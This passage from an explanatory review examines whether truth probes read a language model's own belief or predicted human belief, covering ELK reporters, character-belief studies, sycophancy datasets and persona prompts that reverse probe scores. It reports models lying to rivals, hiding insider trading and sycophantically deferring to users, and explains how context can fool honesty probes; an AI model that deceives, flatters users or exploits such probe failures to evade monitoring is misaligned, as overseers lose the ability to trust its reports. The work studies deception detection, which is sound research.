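Since both reporters fit the labels equally well, the result depends on which one the training method tends to find. Many methods favour simple functions, and at first sight the translator seems simpler, because it only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, while the simulator has to specify how people reason about all of them together.

But human reasoning takes a fixed amount of description to specify, while translation can take more as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. In their example, people can see only how many cells are on in each large region. They have learned to recognise moving objects by changes in these counts, and to predict where the objects will go. The predictor, however, tracks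 every cell.

To report where an object is, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up. A 5-cell pattern has a short description, but the description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules people use for the objects, such as "this kind moves diagonally at speed 1", and these need not get much longer for larger objects. So for large enough objects, the simulator can be the simpler function, even though the predictor follows only a few simple rules.

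Penalising computation instead of complexity gives training a better chance of producing the translator. The predictor has already computed what happens in the vault, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to reason from the video as a person would. But looking up anything in a very large predictor might take a long time, and the training questions might require only easy human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this a weaker counterexample than their others, and leave open whether a well-chosen dataset could make honesty take less computation than simulation.

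The proposals submitted in response to the call for solutions ran into similar trouble. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among the 197 entries and a counterexample to each. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer for a safe diamond and a perfect fake, whose videos are identical. But a reporter could earn this reward by using details of the predictor's state as random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find possible.

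Another idea was to penalise reporters that would be useful for predicting people. A reporter could avoid the penalty by simulating a person in such a scrambled way that nobody could adapt the simulation to other predictions. The organisers took such counterexamples seriously because, if human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a randomised or scrambled version may still be simpler and faster. A linear probe can't use either trick, because it only computes a weighted sum.

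### Labelled truth probes have the same problem

Among labelled truth probes, the direct translator corresponds to a probe that reads the model's own belief, and the human simulator corresponds to a probe that reads a prediction of what a human would believe. Simple statements about cities and numbers can't separate the two probes because the two beliefs agree, just as both reporters give the same answer when a theft is obvious. The ally conversations in Jayabahu's game produce an exact tie of this kind in a real model.

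Tests of default belief only partly avoid this problem. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the assistant agreed with the accepted answer, so their results do not show what a probe would report when the assistant knows better than people.

Researchers increasingly have another model label the data, so a probe might learn that model's judgement rather than a person's. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detectors for false statements by language models, used GPT-5 mini as the judge and compared its verdicts with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. The two agreed on 95.3 percent. The judge rejected almost all the answers that people had marked wrong, but it also rejected 8.5 percent of those they had marked correct, typically because the answers were hedged or incomplete.

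A probe trained on these verdicts could learn to treat hedging as a sign of falsehood, and it would then match the judge's labels better than a probe that read only truth. For a second dataset, of long factual answers, the judge relied on its own knowledge, without reference answers or web searches. A probe trained on such labels might also be reading what GPT-5 mini would accept.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also tested linear probes. On a selection of language tasks, probes on a strong model's activations averaged 72 percent accuracy when trained on correct labels, and less when trained on a weak model's labels. The researchers then trained the strong model itself on the weak labels and fitted a new probe with correct ones, which reached 78 percent. Training the model on flawed labels made the right answers easier to read from its activations, but the researchers still used correct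 labels to find them.

### Why the problem should grow with capability

How far a model's own belief differs from its prediction of human belief depends on how much it knows compared with people.

| The model knows | Own belief and predicted human belief | Can people check where they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than people | Nearly always agree | Almost always |
| About as much as people | Differ on some misconceptions and obscure facts | Usually, with some research |
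| More than people | Differ wherever people lack the answer or would get it wrong | Often not |

A model with less knowledge than the people who label its data has little basis for disagreeing with them. If it learned from its training text that informed people consider Canberra the capital of Australia, it would normally treat that as true. When it has no information about a fact, it usually has none about what people believe about it either. In such a model, a single feature may represent both what is true and what people believe. If a probe gives a wrong answer, people can correct it.

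A model with about as much knowledge as people have will still have some that a particular labeller lacks, and lack some that the labeller has. It may represent a proverb as false while predicting that most people believe it, so separate features for truth and for what people believe would be useful to it. Researchers can look up the right answer and see which feature the probe follows. This makes such models the best ones for studying the problem, but it also means researchers could correct a bad probe before it did much harm.

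When a model knows more than people do, the cases that would expose a human simulator are harder to label. In the vault example, the model can tell a perfect fake from the real diamond, but the people watching can't. Such a model is also likely to be better at predicting what those people will conclude, and its concepts may be further from theirs, which makes translation more complicated. A probe that reads human belief could therefore fail on the questions people need it for, even if it is right on every question they can check.

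The same model can be in all three positions at once on different topics. For example, it may know more than people about protein structures and less about what is in their kitchens. Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee a worse probe, because a more capable model may represent the truth more clearly as well as predict people better. Experiments are needed to find out which feature a probe will pick up.

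### Is a linear probe too simple to simulate a person?

Christiano himself gave the most important reply to the argument as it applies to truth probes. In his comments to Burns about CCS, he said that if a model represents truth linearly, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the dishonest strategies in the 2021 report. Working out what a person would conclude from a video takes many steps of reasoning, which a weighted sum of activations can't carry out. A linear probe can therefore report human belief only if the model has already computed that belief and stored it in an easily readable form.

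This makes the simplicity argument much weaker. In the Game of Life example, the argument favors the simulator because it is shorter to write out than the translator, but both are far longer than a single weighted sum. If the model has a direction for "the diamond is in the room" and none for "people will think the diamond is in the room", a probe trained on easy scenes will find the direction for the diamond being in the room.

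A language model may also store what people would believe. Burns expected any model trained to predict human text to represent something like what a human would say. Christiano and colleagues had also considered a reporter that reuses the predictor's own model of people, and thought this almost inevitable if the two were trained together. They set this case aside in 2021 because they thought a reporter able to model people by itself posed the harder problem. A linear probe cannot model people by itself, so for linear probes reuse is the case that matters. Christiano and colleagues also note that even a single neuron that seems to show whether there is a diamond might be a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron, though its connections to other neurons might reveal this.

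If a model stores both features, a labelled probe will generally read a mixture. Suppose the model's own belief lies along one direction with strength t, and predicted human belief along another, at right angles to it, with strength h. Everyday truths then lie at (t, h) and everyday falsehoods at (−t, −h). Subtracting the average falsehood from the average truth gives the probe direction (2t, 2h). A statement that the model treats as true but expects people to reject lies at (t, −h), so its score is

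2t · t + 2h · (−h) = 2(t² − h²)

With t = 3 and h = 2, the score is 10, against 26 for an everyday truth. The probe still classifies the statement correctly, but by a smaller margin. With t = 2 and h = 3, the score is −10 and the probe classifies the statement as false. Its accuracy on everyday statements is perfect in both cases. A probe trained on labels can therefore depend on salience much as CCS does.

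A model might also store human belief linearly but not its own belief. Burns worried that a model's superhuman knowledge might have no connection to language, like that of MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and other games without any text. Christiano said he was much less clear on why a model that understood things people don't would represent claims about them in a very simple way. He still thought the model was more likely than not to do so, at least for some time after models had passed human level. Burns put the chance at 75 to 80 percent, counting cases in which the model would first need a suitable prompt or a small change in training. If they were wrong, a probe fitted to everyday facts could settle on human belief because the model had no other suitable feature.

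Some evidence suggests that models store what people believe separately from what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate false claims that people of a past era believed from those they would have rejected. The direction they found was nearly at right angles to their truth probe's direction, so the truth probe gave it almost no weight. The new probe might instead be detecting how plausible a claim sounds, and a model could represent the beliefs of a past era quite differently from those of people today. The result makes it unlikely that this truth probe was reading historical opinion, but the probe could still have been reading the modern consensus.

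## Beliefs attributed to other people: story characters and the user

A character in a story can be wrong about something the reader knows. If a language model keeps track of what the character believes, its activations contain a belief that differs from the facts, and a truth probe might pick up either the character's belief or the facts. The same problem arises in a conversation when the user is mistaken.

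### Stories in which a character is mistaken

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for attributed beliefs using short stories. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version ends with a statement about the pitcher, with one label for whether Noor believes it and another for whether an all-knowing observer would.

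| Version | Statement: the pitcher contains | Noor's view | All-knowing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | False | False |
| Noor misses the swap | almond milk | False | True |
| Noor misses the swap | oat milk | True | False |

A probe that read only the facts would match all of Noor's labels when she sees the swap and none when she misses it.

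Zhu and colleagues ran such stories through two chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They read the activations of individual attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information from one token to another. For each head, they trained one logistic regression probe on the all-knowing labels and another on the character's.

Probes could read the all-knowing view from many heads in Mistral-7B, and the best probe was 98 percent accurate. For the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did much better, with the best reaching 78 percent. When the character was mistaken, that probe was still right 76 percent of the time, while a probe that read only the facts would almost always have been wrong. On some heads, a single probe could read both views, choosing the right one of the four combinations in the table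 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

So the model represents something about what the character believes, and not just the facts. Zhu and colleagues think the all-knowing probe reads the model's own belief, but it could equally read the model's prediction of what a human would believe, since any attentive reader of the story would agree with the all-knowing labels. It could also rely on a much simpler cue. The coworker swaps the milk in both versions, so a probe could get every all-knowing label right by detecting whether the statement describes the pitcher after the swap. A follow-up study decoded the all-knowing view with 95 percent accuracy from a model with only 70 million parameters, which makes a simple cue like this more plausible.

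### What steering changed

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the models use these representations by asking what the character believes and offering two options. Mistral-7B was right 95 percent of the time when the character knew the facts, but only 33 percent of the time when the character was mistaken. Guessing would give 50 percent, so in those cases the model usually attributed its own information to the character.

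They then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in a chosen direction while the model answered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Push | Mistral: character knows | Mistral: character mistaken | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: character knows | DeepSeek: character mistaken | DeepSeek: both |
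|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction for the character's belief had almost no effect on its own. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal for the facts overpowered it. The direction that contrasted the character's belief with the facts doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs. It also helped when applied to questions about what the character would do next.

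DeepSeek-7B became much better on mistaken characters but worse on informed ones, and the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed. The push seems to have made it favour the outdated answer without making it better at telling what each character had seen. Mistral-7B did become better at telling this. Because the push was the same in every story, it could not carry information about what the character saw, so it must have helped Mistral-7B use information the model already had.

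### Small changes to the prompt

In the follow-up study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Probes for the character's view again did worse than probes for the all-knowing view, and worked best from the middle layers onwards. With randomly shuffled labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so they had not simply memorised arbitrary labels.

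The researchers then changed the prompt in four ways that left the right answers the same:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement about the character's belief.
- They added an irrelevant statement from another story.
- They specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, because a character may believe something at the start and not at the end.
- They stated what the character believed at the start.

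The random tokens and the irrelevant statement made probes for the character's view less accurate. Specifying the time, which the researchers had expected to help, generally made them less accurate too. Stating the initial belief was the only addition that helped, but in the stories with a mistaken character it reveals the answer, because the character never learns of the change. Probes for the all-knowing view stayed accurate throughout, at about 95 percent even with the irrelevant statement.

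A probe for an attributed belief may therefore fail because the wording has changed, even if the model still answers questions about the character correctly. This sensitivity to wording also makes it harder to rule out that a truth probe is reading someone else's belief, because failing to find that person's belief in one prompt does not show that the model does not represent it in another.

### Does the model store beliefs and facts separately?

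Decoding two views from a model does not show that the model keeps them in separate places. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters usually completed "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

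To find where a model stores the believed colour, the researchers copied a small part of its activations from one text into another with a different colour. They searched for the part that would change the answer about Anna's belief to the colour in the first text. The part they found also changed the answer about the real colour, with 87 to 95 percent of the effect, depending on the model. The model seems to use the same kind of store, which the researchers call a slot, for the believed colour and the real one.

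The separation appears later, at the end of the question, where a different part of the activations determines whether the answer gives Anna's view or the facts. When Steele and colleagues copied this part from a question about someone's belief, the answer switched from the real colour to the believed one in every case. It never switched to the colour in the source text, so the part selects a view and does not carry a colour. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96 percent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

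The slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. In one test, two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in about 99 percent of cases. According to *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2026), a model does this by retrieving what the observed character did and using it to update the observer's belief.

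The choice of token therefore matters for truth probes. A probe over the end of a question might follow whichever view the question asks for. A probe over the word "blue" might read information common to both views, but it need not. In one model, Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the colour words that perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. They used simple sentences with one-word answers, so the results may not carry over to a probe that scores whole statements. But the results suggest that "true in reality" may be one of several views a model can select, rather than a label permanently attached to each fact.

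### Sentences that should not matter

Context can change a probe's score without mentioning anyone's beliefs, and often it should. Someone who reads "Four children are playing in some water" should become more confident that the children are wet. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth probes respond only to relevant sentences like this one.

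They measured how far a probe's score for a statement moved after a relevant sentence, and how far it moved after one that should make no difference. The irrelevant text was either an unrelated sentence or the original with its characters replaced by random ones. Dividing one movement by the other gives

error = |p(statement after irrelevant text) − p(statement alone)| / |p(statement after relevant text) − p(statement alone)|

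For example, suppose "The children are wet" scores 0.5 on its own, 0.8 after the sentence about the water, and 0.7 after an unrelated sentence. The error is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. A probe that ignored irrelevant text would have an error of 0.

In Llama-2-7B, probes trained on statements without context had errors of about 0.7 to 1.2, so irrelevant text moved their scores about as much as relevant text did. Training the probes on statements with relevant context reduced the errors to between 0.4 and 0.8. Errors were not consistently lower in the larger Llama-2-13B. When the error is near 1, a change in score is poor evidence that the model's belief has changed. The change itself may be small, because some of these probes barely responded to relevant text either.

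Schouten and colleagues also tested whether a model treats a sentence as false when the text calls it "incorrect", or relies on its own evaluation of the sentence. The version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions leaned more towards accepting the text's assertion in its later layers, even where this conflicted with its own evaluation. A probe on such a model might partly measure what somebody in the conversation has asserted. However, the data mentioned no particular people, and Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the model's beliefs from commonly held ones.

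### When the user is wrong or expects a lie

Ying and colleagues tested probes on statements that conflict with what the user believes or expects. They began with five kinds of ordinary truth:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
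| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" describes acceptable behaviour. |

In all but the ethical examples, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with a true or false statement. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations, averaged over the reply. Probes trained on any one kind of truth also worked on the others and on some deception tests from earlier studies, such as one in which a model hides insider trading.

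The *sycophancy* set uses multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The researchers first recorded the model's answer to each question, say A. They then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, and stated an answer. If the user said D and the model switched to D, the researchers counted the reply as a lie. For comparison, they kept the question and the expert the same but had the expert say A, and the model answered A. The model switched in only 8.5 percent of cases overall.

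In the *expectation-inverted* set, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because this user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

Probes trained on ordinary truth did barely better than chance on both sets. To see what this implies, compare their AUROC with those of probes that read only one thing:

| What the probe reads | Sycophancy | Inverted expectations |
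|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| What the user believes | About 0.5 | Near 0 |
| What the user expects the model to say | About 0.5 | Near 1 |
| Measured: probes trained on ordinary truth | About 0.55 | About 0.55 |

The sycophancy column assumes that the model's original answer was correct. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions where it was. The model agrees with the user in both halves of every pair in this set, so a probe that read the user's belief would score at chance, which fits the measured score. But on the inverted set, a probe that read the user's belief should have ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, and a probe for expected answers should have ranked almost every pair correctly, and neither happened.

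A mixture of truth and the user's expectation could explain the score on the inverted set. When a user asks for a fact, the true answer is also the expected one, so a probe could learn to rely on both. When the user expects a lie, the two signals conflict and may roughly cancel out. A mixture would not explain the sycophancy result. The user expects all the answers there, so the part of the probe that tracks truth should still have separated right answers from wrong ones. Either the probe could not detect truth in replies such as "I believe the best answer is (D)", or the model no longer represented its original answer as true in the usual way.

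A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. It should have scored near 1 if it had learned to detect expected answers, and near 0 if it had learned only literal truth with the labels reversed. The score is closer to 0, so even when the user has asked for lies, the model's activations seem to retain part of the usual difference between true and false statements.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did about as well on each set as the best probe for that set. This combined probe tracks honesty as the researchers define it, which depends partly on what the user expects. It has to score true statements highly after an ordinary request and false ones highly after a request for lies, so its scores don't always track literal truth.

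### Has the model lied or changed its mind?

Calling the sycophantic replies lies assumes that the model still believes its original answer. But an expert's opinion is evidence, like the professor's answer in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60 percent and answer D 20 percent. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, then says D. By Bayes' rule, the odds of D against A become

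(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.2/3) = 0.16 / 0.04 = 4

D is now four times as likely as A, so the model should switch. If it had started with 96 percent on A and 1 percent on D, A would still be eight times as likely as D.

This matches Ying and colleagues' finding that the model switched less often when it was more confident in its original answer. They tried to exclude uncertain cases by keeping only answers with a probability above 50 percent, but the example shows that this did not exclude them all. Some of the supposed lies may be sincere, and a probe that read the model's own belief would then be right not to flag them.

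*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) interprets sycophancy about facts in a similar way, as updating towards the user's belief more than the evidence justifies. On this account, a sycophantic model can be gullible without being dishonest. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to separate the effect of evidence from deference to the user, by comparing how far a model shifts towards a belief when a third party holds it with how far it shifts when the user does. The same comparison would be useful for probes. If a probe's score changed equally in both cases, the model would probably be treating the opinion as evidence. A larger change when the user holds the belief would suggest sycophancy, but would not show whether the model had come to believe the answer or was only saying it.

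*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) shows that reasoning models represent how strongly they favor the correct answer over a user's wrong suggestion, not only whether they will give in. Its probes could predict the ratio of the two answers' probabilities from the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning. But this ratio also measures which answer the model is about to give, so predicting it doesn't show whether the model has changed its belief or decided to please the user.

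Training a model to be an assistant seems to widen the gap between sycophancy and ordinary truth. For this comparison, Ying and colleagues trained probes on every ordinary kind of truth except the ethical one. On sycophancy, the probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when they constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

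Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes sycophancy. Another possibility is that assistant training makes a model give more credence to what users assert. The model would then represent a user's wrong answer more like a true statement, making the error harder to detect with ordinary truth probes. The result for the instruction-trained OLMo model fits this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

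### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues explain their results with the *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis*, which holds that a model contains some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and some in between. A probe trained on one domain may combine several of these directions, and it will transfer to other domains only as far as those directions do.

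To find the general directions, they trained a series of probes on all domains, each at right angles to the earlier ones, much as Roger had done with CCS. The first five directions all worked well across domains. After removing the general directions, they could still train accurate probes for single domains, but most of these performed close to chance on other domains.

The angle between two probes turned out to be a poor guide to whether they read the same thing. Probes for definitional and empirical truth were nearly at right angles, yet one transferred to the other with an AUROC of 0.99. The reason is that activations have 8,192 dimensions in this model but vary mainly along fewer than 100, and the ordinary angle counts all of them equally. Ying and colleagues therefore used a measure that takes account of the variation:

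similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations (how they vary together). The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This correlation accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary angle. The near-right angle that Sturgeon and colleagues found between their probes for truth and for historical belief is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the probes read different things.

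To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama 8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5 percent more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small and came mostly from questions where the model already favoured the correct answer.

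One reason the general direction did not help may be that the test contained only factual questions. The researchers had also used sycophancy data to find this direction, so it mixed what matters for facts with what matters for agreeing with a user. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. Another possibility is that the general direction is just a sum of specific ones. A probe can add up several features that the model uses only separately to choose its answers, and the sum can still detect falsehoods in every domain. Such a direction would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards of accuracy and uniformity but not their standard of use, so it would be a poor candidate for the model's own belief.

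Mendozza and Søgaard are more optimistic in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026). They applied the same four standards and found that training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across domains, and that steering along probe directions reliably changed models' behaviour. But a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that a direction represents belief. Ying and colleagues' general direction also changed the model's answers, making them slightly worse.

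## What probes report while the model plays a character

When a model reads about a mistaken character, the character's belief need not affect what the model itself says. When a prompt asks the model to be the character, the belief turns up in the model's own replies. Suppose a system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells a model that it is a flat-earther, and the model then replies that the Earth is flat. A probe for the model's own belief should score this reply as false. If a probe scores it as true, it could be following any of three things:

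- the *persona's belief*, because the flat-earther accepts the reply
- the *expected answer*, because the context makes this reply likely, whatever anyone believes
- *obedience*, because the reply does what the prompt asked.

In other situations, the expected answer and the character's belief can be told apart. A character who lies gives the expected answer without believing it, and a character can hold a mistaken belief without any instruction to voice it. The experiments below use both kinds of situation and change only the prompt or the conversation, not the model's weights.

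### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B from yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity. They completed each question with both "Yes" and "No", recorded the activation at that word, and trained a logistic regression to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Because the researchers supply the answer, the probe can score answers that the model would never give.

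They then measured how far apart the probe puts the two answers to each question:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's weighted sum before σ is applied, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. Suppose that for "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" the probe scores "No" at 4 and "Yes" at −3. The question then adds 7 to the margin. If the two scores were swapped, it would subtract 7. Shifting both scores by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged.

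Their first test was a scripted chat of three exchanges. The user says it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. The model agrees and then gives two false answers, one of which is that every Fortune 500 company is in Antarctica. On science questions outside the training set, the margin shrank after the user's announcement and became negative after the false answers. A direction they had fitted to ethical questions also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99 percent to 12 percent.

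Someone playing opposite day still knows that sound can't cross a vacuum. Only the expected answer changes, so a probe whose output changes with it must have been tracking the expected answer or obedience, at least in part. Lampinen and colleagues suspected this. Post-training rewards factual answers, so a feature for "the right thing to say here" would match factuality until a prompt called for false answers. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data, still labelled by the facts, and used the resulting, more robust probe from then on.

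In Jayabahu's game, a model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Two of the models trained with rewards never learned to reverse the truth for rivals and gave every rival the same answer, whatever the secret value was. Probes fitted only on allies still ranked these models' rival conversations mostly by the true value. In models that reliably told rivals the opposite of the truth, such probes read the true value perfectly in earlier layers but reversed it in later ones. Jayabahu took the activations from the last token before the answer, where the later layers are preparing the model's answer.

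### Conversations that reverse the score

Lampinen and colleagues next replayed two longer conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. They tested general facts and questions on the topic of each conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia (subjective experiences)?"

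Scores for general facts stayed roughly where they were. On the topic of the conversation, the margin turned negative, so the probe now placed the non-factual answers on the factual side. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way, as its accuracy in percent shows:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99 | 95 | 95 |
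| Consciousness | 86 | 36 | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78 | Not tested | 0 |

The labels for the consciousness questions count a denial of experience as factual, which is disputable, but the chakras questions have clearer answers and gave the same result. The reversal also appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could read factuality, starting about a third of the way through the model, so reading an earlier layer would not have helped, unlike in Jayabahu's game. Gemma had not written these conversations, but the scores also reversed when the researchers gave it the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies.

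The probe still classified the general facts correctly, so the long conversation had not simply broken it. A probe that follows the persona's belief would also do this, because somebody who believes in chakras still agrees with everyone else about sound and planets. The sturdier probe can't just follow the expected answer, or it would have failed on its own opposite-day training examples. But it might have learned an exception for the opposite-day prompt and still follow the expected answer everywhere else. The two conversations can't rule this out, because the character's belief and the expected answer agree throughout both.

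The scores might also have changed because the conversation persuaded the model. To test how lasting the change was, Lampinen and colleagues used a scripted debate in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's scores swung back and forth with each message, depending on which side the model was playing. Someone weighing the arguments would be unlikely to change their mind every time the other side spoke, so the researchers attribute the swings to role-play and not to a change in what the model knows. They also added one final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the chakras scores part of the way back, though not above chance, and unexpectedly reduced the margin for general facts.

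Fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations. In two further scripts, the user asks for a story and the model writes one. Scores for questions on the story's subject barely moved when the story was about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more when it was about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test. So for scores to shift much, the model has to have spoken as someone who accepts the false statements, and having them in the context isn't enough.

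Contrast-consistent search did worse than the labelled probe. Lampinen and colleagues trained it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that correctly classified at least 90 percent of new general facts when no conversation came before the facts. After a long conversation, many of these probes scored below chance even on general facts, and most scored near or below chance on the topic of the conversation. A probe trained without labels can therefore classify settled facts correctly in one context and misclassify the same facts in another.

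The effect of an intervention can also reverse. The researchers found a direction in Gemma's activations just before the answer, and pushing the activations along it made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. The effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation.

One way to picture these failures is that the context rotates the direction that separates true from false, while the probe's direction stays fixed. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured this rotation in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they took the difference between the activations for a true and a false completion, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and computed the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90°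 in early layers and fell in the middle layers, but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

If the truth direction turns by an angle θ, a probe along the original direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between true and false statements, or half at 60°. The probe ranks true statements below false ones only if the turn exceeds 90°, so a turn has to be large to explain a reversal. Adarsh and colleagues used passages such as fact-checks and film summaries, not role-play. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports a similar effect for characters. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona the model has adopted, and probes fitted to the default assistant may work less well on other personas.

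### Fifteen characters who get the facts wrong

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on characters who are wrong about particular facts. They wrote 15 short system prompts, five each for people of today (such as an astrologer and a conspiracy theorist), people from fictional worlds (such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a Party member from *1984*) and people from the past (such as a medieval physician and a phrenologist). The prompts described the characters but did not tell the model how to answer.

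Each question has a yes-or-no answer that the character would get wrong, and the model replies in one short sentence. The researchers kept only the questions that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B all answered correctly as the default assistant and incorrectly in character. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, two per question from each model.

In this dataset, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting character prompts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and ignoring the answers. Several of the earlier probes are especially vulnerable to this problem because their training data also paired honest and dishonest replies with different instructions. In a second version, called *shared-persona prefill*, both answers follow the character's prompt. The conspiracy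 theorist says in one answer that the Moon landing was filmed in a Hollywood studio, and in the other that it was real, using the words the model had used as an assistant.

The prompt no longer gives away the label, but the test is now harder in another way because the true answer is out of character. It conflicts with the persona's belief, is less likely than the false answer in this context, and disobeys the instruction to be a conspiracy theorist. A low score would not show which of these three differences the probe was tracking.

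Even with a shared prompt, the answers also differ in style, because the true ones are in the assistant's voice and the false ones are in the character's. On the Moon landing, for example, the assistant appeals to evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist calls the hoax obvious. A probe that recognised the assistant's voice would do well on this test without detecting truth.

### Scoring games, Nora and brackets

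To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller datasets. In each, the two answers are worded nearly the same, and the true one lacks a property that true answers usually have.

The model plays a quiz in which only false answers earn points. After 16 rounds, nearly all with false answers, the user asks whether 11 is a prime number. The model is then more likely to answer "No" than "Yes". In every test item, it was more likely to give the false answer than the true one.

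*Persona belief.* The system prompt asks the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. It also says that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The two candidate replies use the same sentence, except that one gives 42 and the other gives 13.

*Instruction compliance* covers sums in which the correct answer is in the wrong brackets. For example, when the prompt demands square brackets, the correct answer might be "(13)" and the incorrect one "[11]".

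The next table gives the AUROC one would expect from a probe that followed only one thing.

| What the probe follows | Shared persona | Scoring game | Nora | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default belief | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Persona's belief | Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Expected answer | Near 0 | Near 0 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Obedience | Near 0 | Unclear | About 0.5 | Near 0 |

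Some entries are unclear because of how the situations are set up. The game rewards false answers, but its instructions don't tell the model to give them. The user's message also states the factual answer in each round, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the reply matches it. In the brackets test, neither candidate is what the model would normally say.

### How the earlier probes did

The eight earlier probes are all linear and differ mainly in their training data:

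- *Plain facts* uses true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, with their negations, as in Marks and Tegmark's work and *Truth is universal*. Von Klinski and colleagues added a variant, *facts in chat*, which presents the same statements as an assistant's replies.
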